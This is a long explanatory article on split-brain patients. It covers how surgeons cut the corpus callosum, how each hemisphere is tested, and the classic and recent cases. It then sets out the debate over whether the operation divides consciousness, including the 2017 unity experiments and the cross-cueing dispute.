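# Split-brain patients, the left-hemisphere interpreter and the unity of the self

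## The operation, the patients and how each hemisphere is tested

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the largest bundle of nerve fibres joining the two hemispheres of the brain. Split-brain patients are people whose corpus callosum has been cut completely. Most of those who take part in research talk, walk and recognise their friends much as they did before the operation. Under careful testing, though, they can act correctly on information they cannot put into words.

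Psychologists have studied these patients since the early 1960s, and the results have led to two long arguments. One is about whether the operation divides a person's consciousness along with the brain. The other began when the American neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga noticed that patients would give plausible but false reasons for things their left hands had done. He attributed this to a system in the left hemisphere, which he named the interpreter, and argued that it also gives everyone the sense of being one self. There is now similar doubt about AI systems' explanations of their own behaviour. The evidence from split-brain patients comes from a small number of people, tested in a particular way.

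### What surgeons cut and what they leave

In some people with epilepsy, seizures spread from one side of the brain to the other through the corpus callosum. Callosotomy, the surgery that cuts the corpus callosum wholly or partly, limits that spread. Surgeons reserve it for seizures that resist medication, often drop attacks, which make a person fall suddenly. It helps most people who have it for drop attacks. *The Multi-Center Callosotomy Outcomes Registry (M-CORE)* reports that an average of 5.4 years after surgery, 66 patients had no more drop attacks, 59 had improved but still had them, and 22 had not improved.

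Several smaller bundles, including the anterior and hippocampal commissures, also connect the hemispheres. Commissurotomy cuts these as well as the corpus callosum, while callosotomy spares them. Writers often treat the two words as synonyms. *The Allocation of Attention to Learning of Goal-Directed Actions* rightly calls this inappropriate, because patients in the literature differ in whether these smaller bundles were cut. The Californian patients of the 1960s had commissurotomies, though Gazzaniga (1988) wrote only that researchers presumed the anterior commissure and corpus callosum were both cut in that group. Later patients from the eastern United States, and a new group in Germany, still have the anterior commissure.

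Every patient also keeps the connections deep beneath the cortex. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) points out that one structure there, the superior colliculus, receives visual information from both hemispheres and sends information back to both. So "split" describes the cortex, and even there it can overstate the separation.

### How information reaches one hemisphere

The method depends on the brain's crossed wiring. When the eyes are fixed on a point, everything to the left of it is in the left visual half-field, and everything to the right is in the right half-field. Information from each half-field goes first to the opposite hemisphere. Both eyes take in both half-fields, so covering one eye does not isolate a hemisphere. In an intact brain, the corpus callosum joins the two halves of the picture, and people notice no division between them.

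Touch and movement cross over too. The right hemisphere receives what the left hand feels and controls the fine movements of its fingers, and the left hemisphere does the same for the right hand. The crossing is less complete in the upper arm, which both hemispheres help to move. A hemisphere's control of the hand or arm on its own side is called ipsilateral control, and its extent is still unsettled. Speech is the most lopsided function, produced by the left hemisphere in most people.

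Sound is harder to confine to one hemisphere because each ear sends signals to both. This lets the experimenter give spoken instructions to both hemispheres at once, though the right may understand them less well.

A picture left on a screen would quickly reach both hemispheres, because the patient would look at it. Experimenters therefore ask the patient to stare at a central point and flash the picture to one side for about 100 to 150 milliseconds. The eyes take roughly a fifth of a second to start moving towards something new, so the picture is gone before an eye movement can bring it into the other half-field.

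*The disconnection syndrome* (Seymour, Reuter-Lorenz and Gazzaniga, 1994) describes the usual precautions. A fixation point came on, a warning beep followed half a second later, and then digits appeared for about 150 milliseconds, centred about seven degrees to the side (a little finger at arm's length covers about one degree). When both digits fell in one half-field, the side varied unpredictably, so the patient gained nothing by looking away from the centre early. An experimenter watched the patient's eyes throughout.

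Brief flashes limit what a patient can read or examine. In the 1970s Eran Zaidel avoided this limit with a contact lens carrying a small screen that blocked one half-field. The lens moved with the eye, so a patient could scan a page for up to half an hour while only one hemisphere received the image. For touch tests, patients are blindfolded, and one recent study also used a towel to muffle any sound that might identify the object.

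### A standard trial

Suppose a picture of a spoon flashes in the patient's left visual field. The image reaches the right hemisphere but cannot cross the corpus callosum to the left, as it would in an intact brain. When the experimenter asks what appeared, the left hemisphere answers. It never received the image, so the patient says that nothing was there, or guesses.

Next the experimenter asks the patient to feel among several hidden objects with the left hand. The patient picks out the spoon, because the right hemisphere received the picture and controls that hand. If the experimenter asks what the hand is holding, the patient still cannot say, since touch from the left hand also goes to the right hemisphere. When the same picture flashes on the right, the patient names it.

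De Haan and colleagues note that patients can report, even in speech, that something appeared on the left and where it was, so patients who said "I saw nothing" may have meant that they could not tell what it was. This finding is part of the case that consciousness stays whole after the operation.

### Same-hemisphere and between-hemisphere trials

A patient who fails to name a spoon might have poor sight on the left, be tired or have misunderstood the task, so researchers compare two kinds of trial. In same-hemisphere trials, the hemisphere that receives the stimulus also produces the response. In between-hemisphere trials, one hemisphere receives the stimulus and the other has to respond, or each receives half of what the task requires. The disconnection syndrome is success on same-hemisphere trials together with failure on between-hemisphere trials.

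Seymour and colleagues asked three patients whether two digits were the same or different. Guessing would give 50 per cent. These are the percentages correct when the patients answered with the right hand:

| Patient | Both digits on the left | Both digits on the right | One digit on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.W. | 87.2 | 99.3 | 47.6 |
| V.P. | 97.9 | 99.3 | 55.4 |
| D.R. | 51.6 | 92.3 | 50.5 |

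J.W. and V.P. could do the task well with either hemisphere but could only guess when the digits fell on opposite sides. J.W.'s between-hemisphere score comes from 576 trials, so bad luck is very unlikely to explain it. D.R.'s score in the last column is similar, but her right hemisphere could not do the task even when it received both digits, so her failure across the midline may have had nothing to do with the missing connection.

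In the most recent study of this type, *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested four German patients at the bedside. They counted a patient as showing disconnection syndrome on a task if same-hemisphere scores beat chance and between-hemisphere scores did not. In one test, an experimenter touched the fingers of a blindfolded patient, TJ. She pointed to the spot correctly with the thumb of the same hand 26 times out of 26, but showed the matching spot on the other hand only 4 times out of 30, about chance. When the experimenters put an object in her left hand and asked her to name it, she insisted that she felt nothing there, though she had located every touch on that hand correctly.

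TJ's result is hard to dismiss. Other results in the study are weaker because the patients completed so few trials that they needed nearly perfect scores to beat chance. The patient NR named three of five objects in his left hand, which the study counts as a failure even though guessing would average one. Bekir and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue and frustration kept the number of trials low.

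The paper's title refers to their fourth patient, BT. For technical reasons, the surgeons had left about one centimetre of his splenium, the rear end of the corpus callosum. According to the textbook map, that part carries visual information and a part further forward carries touch, so the team expected BT to match pictures across the midline but fail with touch. But he passed every test. He matched touches between his hands 10 times out of 10, named four of five objects in his left hand, and judged correctly nine times out of 10 whether the same number of fingers was shown on both sides.

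BT is one man, first examined almost six years after surgery, and his brain may have reorganised around the remnant. Some earlier patients with only the splenium left did show selective failures when researchers tested them within months of surgery. But BT's result means that anyone who reports information crossing a split brain first has to show that the cut was complete. Seymour and colleagues had already raised this issue about L.B., a Californian patient who supplied much of the evidence for such crossing. Two of his three scans showed a small unidentified patch in the region of the splenium, and only the latest looked clear.

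### From "no effect" to W.J.

Surgeons in Rochester, New York, first cut the corpus callosum to treat epilepsy around 1940. Andrew Akelaitis examined the patients and found no consistent change in behaviour or ability, and for about twenty years the accepted view was that the operation had very little effect. This was a strange result for a structure that contains over 200 million fibres, by the estimate in Sperry's *Forebrain Commissurotomy and Conscious Awareness* (1977).

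Roger Sperry, a neurobiologist at the California Institute of Technology, studied the puzzle in animals. His group cut the corpus callosum in cats and monkeys. *A little history goes a long way* explains that they also cut the optic chiasm, where the nerves from the two eyes partly cross, so that each eye sent signals only to the hemisphere on its own side. The animals seemed normal, but neither hemisphere could use what the other had learned through its eye, and the two could even learn opposite rules. In one experiment, Colwyn Trevarthen used polarising filters so that, from the same rewarded choices, one hemisphere of a monkey learned to pick circles and avoid crosses while the other learned the reverse.

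The human test came with W.J., a 48-year-old war veteran. Gazzaniga, then a new graduate student in Sperry's laboratory, examined W.J. before the operation. In an *Interview with Michael Gazzaniga* (2011) he recalled that W.J. named pictures in either half-field and unseen objects in either hand. Expectations in the laboratory were low, partly because a young patient born without a corpus callosum had recently shown no deficit. (Such people often show none, probably because the brain develops other arrangements from the start.)

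A month after surgery, W.J. sat in front of the same screen. He could describe what appeared on the right but nothing on the left, yet he easily pointed to the things on the left when Gazzaniga asked him to point instead of speak. This is stronger evidence than a test done only after surgery, because W.J.'s earlier results rule out an old weakness on the left side. Gazzaniga, Bogen and Sperry (1962) reported the case in *Some functional effects of sectioning the cerebral commissures in man* and contrasted it with the earlier negative reports.

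Akelaitis missed it because he lacked tests that confined both the stimulus and the response to one side, and Sperry thought that the left hemisphere's command of language had masked the remaining deficits. Gazzaniga and others have also suspected that some of the early cuts were incomplete. BT's normal scores make this more plausible, but they don't show whether the cuts in Rochester were incomplete.

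### The patients outside the laboratory

Many people have had a callosotomy, but few suit this research. Candidates for the surgery often have other neurological or developmental problems, and participants need a cleanly severed corpus callosum and the patience for long, dull testing sessions. Most of the classic findings come from fewer than a dozen people, known in the literature by their initials.

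Split-brain patients differ in what surgeons cut and in when they had the operation, some as teenagers and others in their fifties. V.P. retains a few callosal fibres at both ends, although she mostly behaves like a patient with a complete cut, and she can speak from either hemisphere. NR carried out spoken commands with both hands. A result from one patient may reflect that person's brain before surgery, or years of adjustment since, as much as the missing corpus callosum.

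In daily life the tested patients seem unremarkable. Joseph Bogen, the neurosurgeon who co-wrote the report on W.J., called this their "social ordinariness", and the patients say they feel unchanged. Part of the reason is that outside the laboratory they are free to move their eyes, so glancing around a room shows all of it to both hemispheres. Both hemispheres also hear the same conversation. *The corpus callosum and creativity revisited* adds that over the years patients develop other ways of sharing information between the hemispheres.

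In the early months after surgery, a patient's hands can work against each other. One woman who had the surgery in 1979 needed two or three hours to buy a week's groceries because whenever she reached for something with her right hand, her left hand interfered. The trouble eased after about a year. W.J., who also had damage to the front of his right hemisphere from a war wound, sometimes had to knock his left hand off a doorknob with his right.

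Some patients never return to ordinary life. Epilepsy Explained's *Corpus Callosotomy Outcomes* (2026), a summary of a paper in the journal *Epilepsia*, reports that among patients assessed between 2015 and 2022, all but one of those who had the surgery went through an acute disconnection syndrome. Of seven people with normal cognition before a complete callosotomy, the three oldest needed long-term care for lasting deficits. The group is small, but it suggests that "social ordinariness" describes the patients who did well enough to become research subjects. Even for them the evidence is mostly anecdotal, and de Haan and colleagues concede that nobody has observed the patients' behaviour outside experiments systematically or in much detail.

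## Evidence that each hemisphere perceives, values and decides on its own

Sperry came to believe that the operation leaves a patient with two minds. Corballis (2010) quotes a passage in which Sperry wrote that each hemisphere has its own private perceptions, learning and memories, and seems unaware of the other's. But a hemisphere could pick a spoon out of a tray without having a mind, and by the 1970s critics had attacked Sperry's view on philosophical and empirical grounds. The British neuroscientist Donald MacKay argued that a split brain should count as a split mind only if someone shows that each half has its own system for assigning values to events and setting goals and priorities.

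MacKay (1985), in *Machines, Brains, and Persons*, divided an intelligent system into two levels. The lower level chooses actions and corrects them using feedback from the senses. The upper level chooses goals and ranks them when they conflict. Someone carrying a full cup across a room relies on the lower level, but needs the upper level to decide to put the cup down and answer the phone. MacKay thought that in people the upper level can also assess its own priorities, and he suspected that consciousness depends on this. He noted that damage to a small area deep in the brain can make a patient unconscious, whereas surgeons can remove large areas of cortex without this effect. Callosotomy leaves the deep areas connected. On this view, a patient could have two lower levels, each able to steer a hand towards its own target, under a single upper level.

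### The ratings and answers of P.S.

LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A Divided Mind*, argued that one patient passed MacKay's test. P.S. was a right-handed boy who had severe convulsions at about age two, starting in the left temporal region. The seizures returned when he was 10 and became untreatable, and in January 1976 he had a complete callosotomy. His right hemisphere could not speak, but it understood much spoken and written language and could spell words with loose letters. The researchers had seen nothing like this in any other split-brain patient. Because his right hemisphere could spell, they could ask it open questions without supplying possible answers.

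"The right hemisphere's answer" is shorthand here for the answer P.S. gave when the key word appeared only on his left. Whether anyone other than P.S. was answering is disputed.

The first test used 16 words. Some were words that people in earlier research had readily rated from good to bad. Others came from P.S.'s own life: "Paul" (his name), "Liz" (his girlfriend), "car", and "Fonz", a television character he talked about. Each word flashed in one half-field, and he pointed to a number from 1 for "good" to 7 for "bad". The hemispheres often rated the same word quite differently, and the right hemisphere's ratings were consistently more negative. LeDoux and colleagues wrote that it was as if the right hemisphere was in a "bad mood" compared with the left.

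About a month later, P.S. rated 16 words again, all of them personal this time, on a five-point scale from "like very much" to "dislike very much". Both hemispheres gave the same rating to 12 words, including "Mom", "Vermont" and "police", and their ratings of three others were one point apart. The right hemisphere rated the remaining word, "dope", three points more favourably than the left.

LeDoux and colleagues took the first test to show that each hemisphere can have its own values. They found the later agreement unsurprising, since both hemispheres had lived the same life. The rating scale could also explain the first result. P.S. had to remember that low numbers meant good, so a hemisphere that favoured higher numbers would seem negative regardless of how it felt about the words. The second scale had a verbal label for each point, and the ratings were no longer so negative. But the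 words and the question had also changed, so the two tests cannot show whether the change in ratings came from P.S.'s mood or his use of the scale.

The answers P.S. spelled out are harder to explain away. The examiner asked each question aloud, saying "blank" in place of the key words, which then flashed in his left visual field. He answered using two full alphabets of Scrabble letters. For "Who blank?", with "are you?" flashed, he spelled "Paul". He spelled "Liz" for his favourite girl and "car" for his favourite hobby. For his favourite person he spelled "Henry Wi Fozi", apparently an attempt at Henry Winkler, the actor who played Fonzie. He correctly gave the next day as "Sunday" and described his mood as "good". When his left hemisphere was later asked about his mood, it spelled "silly".

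The best-known answer came when the examiner asked P.S., "If you had your choice, what blank would you pick?" and flashed the word "job". His right hemisphere spelled "automobile race". P.S. often said aloud that he would be a draftsman. When the researchers asked him shortly afterwards what he would like to do for a living, he said, "Oh, be a draftsman, I guess."

P.S. could not name the flashed words on any of the trials in which his right hemisphere spelled the answer, so his left hemisphere did not know the question. His left hand did most of the spelling, but his right hand occasionally helped, so the left hemisphere could have finished a word that the left hand had begun. However, the left hemisphere could hardly have thought of "automobile race" without knowing that the question was about jobs.

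So the right hemisphere could give its own answer. It is less clear whether it wanted a different career, because one question was about any job P.S. could imagine having and the other was about how he would earn a living. Many boys with intact brains would answer "racing driver" to the first and name a more practical job for the second. The hemispheres' ratings of "drafting" were also only one point apart in the second rating test.

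LeDoux and colleagues concluded that P.S.'s right hemisphere had a sense of self, feelings and goals for the future, and that it set its own priorities. Eight years later, MacKay accepted that the two halves of a split brain can pursue independent and potentially conflicting goals, but saw no sign that the top, self-assessing level had divided. P.S.'s ratings and spelled answers show preferences that a hemisphere could express without the other knowing the question, which comes close to meeting LeDoux and colleagues' test. But nobody asked either hemisphere to choose between two things it wanted or to reconsider a rating, which is what MacKay's top level is supposed to do.

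The researchers also noticed that P.S. was calm and easy to deal with on a day when his hemispheres agreed about himself, his friends and other matters, but hard to manage on a day when they disagreed. LeDoux and colleagues suggested that each mental system could sense the other's emotions, and that discord produced anxiety, which came out as hyperactivity and aggression. But this evidence compares one good day with one bad day, and the cause could as easily run the other way, with agitation making the boy's ratings more erratic.

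They were more careful about how far the results applied. They wrote that P.S. showed "what can exist, rather than what necessarily exists normally", because his right hemisphere had far more language than those of other patients. His early left-hemisphere seizures may be the reason, since language sometimes develops partly on the right when the left side is damaged in infancy. They also suggested that rich language might be necessary for the richer parts of mental life, as there was no evidence of consciousness in right hemispheres that lacked it. But their tests required a hemisphere to read and, in some cases, spell, so one without language would have failed whether or not it was conscious. Gazzaniga (1987) acknowledged in *Perceptual and Attentional Processes Following Callosal Section in Humans* that the great majority of patients showed little cognitive capacity on the right, and that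 researchers therefore worked with the few who showed more.

### Doing two tasks at once

Experiments on memory and visual search depend much less on language. If the hemispheres work separately, a patient should be able to do two tasks at once that would interfere with each other in an intact brain. A patient who outperforms healthy people is also better evidence than one who fails, because tiredness, poor sight or misunderstanding the task could not improve performance.

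Jeffrey Holtzman and Gazzaniga published a visual memory experiment in 1985, which Gazzaniga's 1987 review describes. The screen showed two three-by-three grids, one in each half-field. In each grid, an X appeared in four squares in turn, each for 150 milliseconds. After a tone, another sequence of four appeared in just one grid, and the person had to say whether it matched the earlier sequence in that grid. On half the trials both grids had shown the same sequence, so there was only one pattern to remember, and on the rest they had shown different sequences.

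The two control participants, whose brains were intact, did well when the sequences were the same but could only guess when they differed. J.W., the split-brain patient, did equally well in both conditions. Gazzaniga proposes that healthy people automatically combine the grids into one large pattern that is too complicated to remember, whereas each of J.W.'s hemispheres had only a small pattern to remember and the two did not interfere with each other.

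The contrast is striking, but it rests on one patient and two controls. Patients rarely do better than healthy people on double tasks, and usually only show less interference between the tasks. Gazzaniga attributed this to the design of the other experiments, some of which made the hemispheres take turns responding. He also argued that J.W. had no extra mental resources, and that the operation had divided a big problem into two manageable ones.

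Steven Luck and colleagues (1994) found a similar advantage in visual search with four patients. Participants looked for a target made of a red square joined to a blue one, among items that were identical except that they were upside down. The display contained two, four or eight items, either all on one side or divided equally between the two. Each additional item makes a search longer, so the researchers could work out the time spent per item from how steeply response times rose. Shipp (2011), in *Interhemispheric integration in visual search*, gives the results in milliseconds per item:

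| Group | All items on one side | Items divided between sides |
|---|---|---|
| Split-brain patients | 49.2 | 27.8 |
| Controls | 44.7 | 39.4 |

The patients searched nearly twice as fast when the display was divided between the two sides as when it was all on one side, as though each hemisphere was searching its own half at the same time. Individual patients searched between 1.5 and 2 times as fast, while the controls improved only slightly, and not significantly. *Guided Visual Search Is a Left-Hemisphere Process in Split-Brain Patients* describes patients as searching twice as fast as normal observers, but the doubling is relative to the patients' own speed on one-sided displays. On these figures, they were nearer 1.4 times as fast as the controls.

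*Guided Visual Search Is a Left-Hemisphere Process in Split-Brain Patients* reports that, in three patients, only the left hemisphere could restrict its search to the relevant items in a display. The right hemisphere did not do this even when it searched faster.

In their letter *Unifying control over the body* (2018), Volz, Steven Hillyard, Gazzaniga and colleagues used the memory and search experiments to argue that the right hemisphere has its own stream of consciousness. Hillyard and Gazzaniga had worked on the original studies. Their opponents had objected that healthy people also sometimes do better with divided displays. Volz and colleagues replied that both experiments had included healthy controls, who showed no sign of being able to process two things independently.

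Healthy people search somewhat faster when a display is divided between the left and right visual fields, and split-brain surgery greatly increases this benefit. In Luck's one-sided displays the items were packed twice as densely, which may have slowed everyone's search. When Shipp spaced them evenly and tested six healthy students, dividing the display made them 21 per cent faster per item at finding the target. By the same measure, Luck's patients were 77 per cent faster. Shipp offers two reasons for the size of the patients' gain. Each hemisphere may have gained its own control of where attention goes next. Each had also certainly lost sight of the items on its own side, so one hemisphere had to search a one-sided display alone.

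The experiments are strong evidence that the hemispheres process information separately, but much weaker evidence that each has its own mind. Healthy people can track about twice as many moving objects when the objects are divided between the two half-fields. De Haan and colleagues explain that each hemisphere tracks the objects in its own half-field independently, yet the person experiences all of them together. Independent processing is evidently compatible with a single point of view in an intact brain. Volz and colleagues answer that the right hemisphere of a split-brain patient does far more than track objects. It can match a picture to a related idea, hold it in memory and start a suitable action without the speaking hemisphere knowing, and they doubt that all this happens without consciousness.

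Attention does not divide completely either. Gazzaniga concluded in 1987 that the attentional system stays largely integrated after the operation, and later work supports him on tasks in which a cue directs the patient's attention. The patients in Luck's study seem to have divided a particular kind of search between their hemispheres, which does not require a general split in attention.

In split-brain patients, the two hemispheres also plan movements more separately. When most people try to draw a circle with one hand and a square with the other, each shape distorts the other and both take longer to start. *The Allocation of Attention to Learning of Goal-Directed Actions* reports that split-brain patients can copy a different shape with each hand at the same time without this interference. The hands carry out two plans, but the experimenter provides both, so the result cannot show whether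 each hemisphere has goals of its own.

### The guessing game

Donald and Valerie MacKay tested whether the hemispheres could hold something like a conversation. They taught J.W. a version of twenty questions in which they flashed a digit in his left half-field and he guessed it aloud. His left hand then pointed up if the number should be higher or down if it should be lower. He kept guessing this way until he said the right number.

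The obvious interpretation is that one hemisphere knew the answer and the other did not, and that they worked it out together as two people would. The right hemisphere had to remember the digit, understand each guess and compare it with the digit. The left had to use the hand's signals to choose its next guess. This was cross-cueing done openly, with a code the experimenters had taught.

De Haan and colleagues instead propose that there is only one person, who knows the digit but has trouble putting it into words. On their reading, guessing helps J.W. find the word, much as running through the alphabet can help someone recall a name. The game alone cannot show which reading is right, because both predict the same sequence of guesses and gestures. Their reading requires an explanation of why J.W. could point correctly but could not simply say the number, and the disconnection syndrome provides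 one.

Even if two agents were playing, the experimenters had given them the same goal. MacKay therefore saw the game as a low-level dialogue and no threat to his view. Neither hemisphere refused to play, changed the rules or tried to make the other lose. Behaviour like that would have been much better evidence of separate priorities.

### When the hands disagree

Patients' hands sometimes work against each other, as they did for the woman who needed hours to buy her groceries and for W.J. at the doorknob. Soon after surgery, some patients also have an "alien hand", which de Haan and colleagues describe as a hand that moves outside the speaking person's control.

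The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter doubts that the patients' lives outside the laboratory are as ordinary as researchers often claim. *Splitting the difference* (2018), a WashU article about her book, mentions a study in which all six split-brain patients had significant and unusual problems in daily life. One hand interfered with the other as a patient tried to dress, and some patients were so indecisive that making breakfast took hours. These problems are more worrying than the scattered anecdotes suggest, though the article does not say how long the patients had been living with the effects of surgery.

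When one hand undoes a button the other has just fastened, it seems to be pursuing a goal. No experimenter suggested that goal, so these conflicts are the most direct evidence that the hemispheres have separate goals. They are still ambiguous, because a hand can act on habit or grasp whatever is in front of it without anyone having decided that it should. People with intact brains also reach for a cake and pull back, and nobody concludes that they have two minds. In split-brain patients, however, the conflict is between the two hands, which fits the surgical separation of the hemispheres. The long breakfasts are harder to interpret, because an observer can't easily tell whether one person is undecided or two are disagreeing.

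Neither conflict nor harmony in a split-brain patient's behavior proves how many agents there are. In *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*, Schechter asks what conflicting intentions would look like in two agents who share a body. Separate agents can also have compatible intentions and coordinate well, as conjoined twins do. A patient who dresses without trouble may have one set of goals, or two sets that both include getting dressed.

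### Testing for separate decisions

De Haan and colleagues propose a more direct test, based on the distinction between independent processing and independent decisions. Even a healthy brain runs many unconscious processes in parallel, so finding two of them in a patient is weak evidence about how many minds the patient has. But if each hemisphere consciously made its own decisions, that would seem to rule out a unified mind.

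Ordinary responses are a poor test of whether each hemisphere decides on its own, because each has some control over both arms. The researchers therefore suggest asking a patient to choose freely among four options and to signal the choice by imagining a particular activity. A brain scanner could then read both hemispheres' choices at the same time. Two independent agents should often choose differently, and uncorrelated choices would be a serious problem for the view that the mind stays whole.

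Matching choices would be much less informative. P.S.'s hemispheres gave identical ratings to 12 of 16 words, which LeDoux and colleagues attributed to a shared life. Two agents with the same memories and tastes might well choose the same holiday or meal. For matches to be informative, the patient would have to choose many times between options that nothing in their past favours, such as four arbitrary numbers.

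## Answers that cross between the hemispheres, and the case for one conscious agent

If the disconnection syndrome were absolute, patients could respond to things on the left only with the left hand, and to things on the right only with the right hand or the voice. Textbooks often state this rule for every patient, but researchers have recorded exceptions almost from the start. In 2017 a group led by Yair Pinto, a psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, argued that the exceptions occur because a single conscious agent still controls the whole body.

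### Exceptions in the older experiments

De Haan and colleagues list several examples. In 1972 Levy, Trevarthen and Sperry flashed composite faces, with half of one person's face on the left and half of another's on the right. When patients picked out the matching face, they mostly went by the left half, whichever hand they used. When they named the face, they mostly went by the right half. The hemisphere whose information they used therefore depended on the task. In 1994 Eviatar and Zaidel found that patients could identify letters in either half-field with either hand, but mostly could not tell whether two letters in opposite half-fields matched.

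Split-brain patients can combine some kinds of visual information across the midline. When one tilted line appears in each half-field, with a gap between them, patients can accurately judge whether the lines would join up or run parallel. They can also tell whether two dots, flashed one after the other on opposite sides, look like a single moving dot. Corballis, who worked on vision, concluded that patients' consciousness is more unified than the early research implied, especially in simpler kinds of perception.

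These exceptions left the size of the barrier unclear. *Conscious unity, split perception* (2017) explains that earlier researchers had described what patients could do without measuring how much each type of response depended on which side of the screen a stimulus appeared. Such descriptions cannot distinguish an absolute barrier, which would suggest two independent agents, from a large but partial one.

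### The 2017 experiments

Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*, tried to measure the barrier between the hemispheres in two patients, D.D.C. and D.D.V. Both had undergone surgery decades earlier, and scans had confirmed that their cuts were complete. Jarrett (2017), in *Looks like we're going to have to re-write the textbooks*, describes five experiments run over several years, all variations on one design. The patient saw something on one side of a screen and responded with the left hand, with the right hand or aloud. Each experiment had many trials, in which the patient chose from fixed options while an eye-tracker checked that the eyes stayed on the centre.

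In the simplest task, the patient had to report whether anything had appeared. In another, the patient had to show where it was. In harder tasks, the patient had to match the tilt of a rectangle, find a picture identical to the one just shown, or choose the word that fitted it. The stimuli included simple shapes, pictures of objects, and dots of the same brightness as the background.

The patients were fully aware that something had appeared, wherever it was on the screen. They scored well above chance on location, tilt and identity on both sides of the screen. The researchers did not find the textbook pattern in any task.

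The side of the screen still mattered a great deal. De Haan and colleagues report that one patient was much better at finding a matching picture when the original had appeared on the left, and much better at choosing the correct word when it had appeared on the right. This fits the usual strengths of the two hemispheres. But the patient did better with pictures on the left even when answering aloud. If the left hemisphere produced the speech, it answered better about pictures shown to the right hemisphere than about pictures shown to itself. This is much harder to reconcile with the classic account than a patient noticing a flash on the "wrong" side.

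The patients also showed the usual deficit. They could compare two shapes or pictures on the same side of the screen, but not on opposite sides.

Finally, the patients rated their confidence. People can sometimes guess correctly about things they have not consciously seen, but they should have little confidence in such guesses. Even on high-confidence trials, it made no difference whether the patients answered by hand or by speaking. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the patients had consciously seen what they reported.

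### One agent with two streams

*The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited* (Pinto, de Haan and Lamme, 2017) proposes a model called "conscious unity, split perception", in which a split brain produces one conscious agent who experiences two parallel streams of visual information that never combine. In this model, patients can report on both sides of the visual field with either hand or by voice because there is one agent, but they cannot compare the two sides because the streams are separate. De Haan and colleagues' review compares this to watching a film whose sound is out of step with the picture, where one viewer receives both but they do not fit together.

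The analogy helps only up to a point. Someone watching a badly synchronised film can still say whether a character is holding the object that the soundtrack describes. If one person sees a circle on the left and a square on the right, it is odd that they cannot say the shapes differ. Pinto's group later called this a paradox and tried to resolve it in their 2023 experiments.

The patients' own accounts support the model. Both said that they saw the whole visual field, felt and controlled their whole body, and had noticed no change in their unity since the operation. The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Split Brain, Undivided Consciousness*, quotes these reports but suggests treating them with caution. If there were two agents, the one that could talk might say the same thing, because it would have no direct access to the other.

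Schechter and Bayne (2021), in *Consciousness after split-brain surgery*, lay out the argument in two steps. Accurate responses with either hand and in speech are supposed to show that the patient is a single agent, and a single agent is supposed to have a unified consciousness. Critics mostly attacked the first step, since two agents could produce the same responses if information, or control of the hands, could cross between the hemispheres by another route.

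### Three ways an answer could cross

One possibility is subcortical transfer, in which information crosses through pathways beneath the cortex that surgeons leave intact. In 1968 Trevarthen concluded from work with split-brain monkeys that visual pathways to the midbrain, which help an animal orient itself, might convey where objects are. These pathways would carry rough information about position better than the details of a picture. Brain scans give some support to subcortical transfer. De Haan and colleagues cite a patient whose major cerebral commissures had all been cut, but in whom activity in at least two pairs of matching regions still rose and fell together about as closely as in healthy people.

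With ipsilateral control, the hemisphere that saw the object moves the hand on its own side of the body, so nothing needs to cross between the hemispheres. The result can look as if the hemispheres had combined their ideas, as two tests of J.W. show. When he saw the word "arrow" on one side and "bow" on the other, his left hand drew a bow and arrow. But two separate drawings would also produce a bow next to an arrow. The researchers then used a pair of words whose joint meaning differs from its parts, showing "hot" to the right hemisphere and "dog" to the left. According to Volz and colleagues, J.W.'s left hand first drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never the food.

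The natural reading is that the right hemisphere drew the fire and the left hemisphere then took over the same hand to draw the dog. Bekir and colleagues cite the same experiments but describe a patient who says "dog" and draws only a fire. That would be an ordinary case of disconnection, with no ipsilateral control. The difference matters because the drawing of the dog is the only evidence that the left hemisphere could guide the left hand.

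Ipsilateral control cannot explain why patients can talk about things on the left. Critics of the one-agent model mainly attribute this to cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere informs the other through behaviour. The best evidence comes from L.B., the Californian patient whose scans left some doubt about his splenium. In 1971 Gazzaniga and Hillyard flashed one of two numbers in the left visual field of L.B. and another patient, C.C. Both could name the number, but they took 200 to 300 milliseconds longer than when it appeared on the right.

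The researchers then showed L.B. any digit from 2 to 9 on the left. He named the digits accurately, but his response time rose linearly with the size of the digit. Someone who simply recognised the digit would have no reason to take longer over 9 than over 3. L.B. explained that he counted silently until a number "stood out". On the cross-cueing account, his left hemisphere did the counting and his right hemisphere, which had seen the digit, gave some signal when the count reached it. Volz and colleagues acknowledge that it was unclear whether the signal was a tiny muscle movement or something inside the brain.

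L.B.'s method works only with a short list that the patient already knows. Zaidel warned that patients develop such strategies when they are shown the same small set of items over and over. Another patient, N.G., could name numbers shown on the left only when there were two to choose from.

The three mechanisms can operate together, but they lead to different expectations:

| Mechanism | How the right hand or the voice answers about the left side | What to expect |
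|---|---|---|
| Subcortical transfer | Pathways below the cortex carry information to the left hemisphere | Position crosses better than detail, and keeping the patient still makes no difference |
| Ipsilateral control | The right hemisphere moves the right hand itself | Simple pointing works without delay, but speech gets no help |
| Cross-cueing | A small movement made by one hemisphere tips off the other | Answers take longer, depend on a short list of options, and suffer if the patient cannot move |

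### The dispute over reaction times

Later in 2017, Volz and Gazzaniga proposed that cross-cueing could explain the results from D.D.C. and D.D.V. In *Cross-cueing cannot explain unified control in split-brain patients*, Pinto, Lamme and de Haan (2017) replied that Volz and Gazzaniga had no substantive evidence for this. Pinto and colleagues mainly argued that patients using a hand to show where something had appeared were not significantly slower on between-hemisphere trials than on same-hemisphere trials, so any signal from one hemisphere to the other would have to be almost instant.

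Volz and colleagues answered in January 2018 that the patients had had many years to practise cross-cueing. A patient who walks or drives needs both hemispheres to react quickly to an obstacle that only one has seen. Volz and colleagues suggested that the cues might be movements of the eyes or facial muscles too small for an observer to notice. They also argued that cross-cueing was not needed to explain the pointing results, because either hemisphere can aim either hand at a target and crude information about position may cross through the midbrain.

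Reaction times cannot test the idea of cross-cueing if slow answers count as evidence of cross-cueing and fast answers count as evidence of well-practised cross-cueing. However, the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the times were equal, and ipsilateral control is enough to explain fast pointing.

The letter makes a stronger case about speech. Several of the 2017 experiments used spoken answers, which ipsilateral control cannot explain, and the researchers did not publish reaction times for them. A delay like L.B.'s would have suggested cross-cueing or some other slow transfer, while no delay would have made cross-cueing much less likely.

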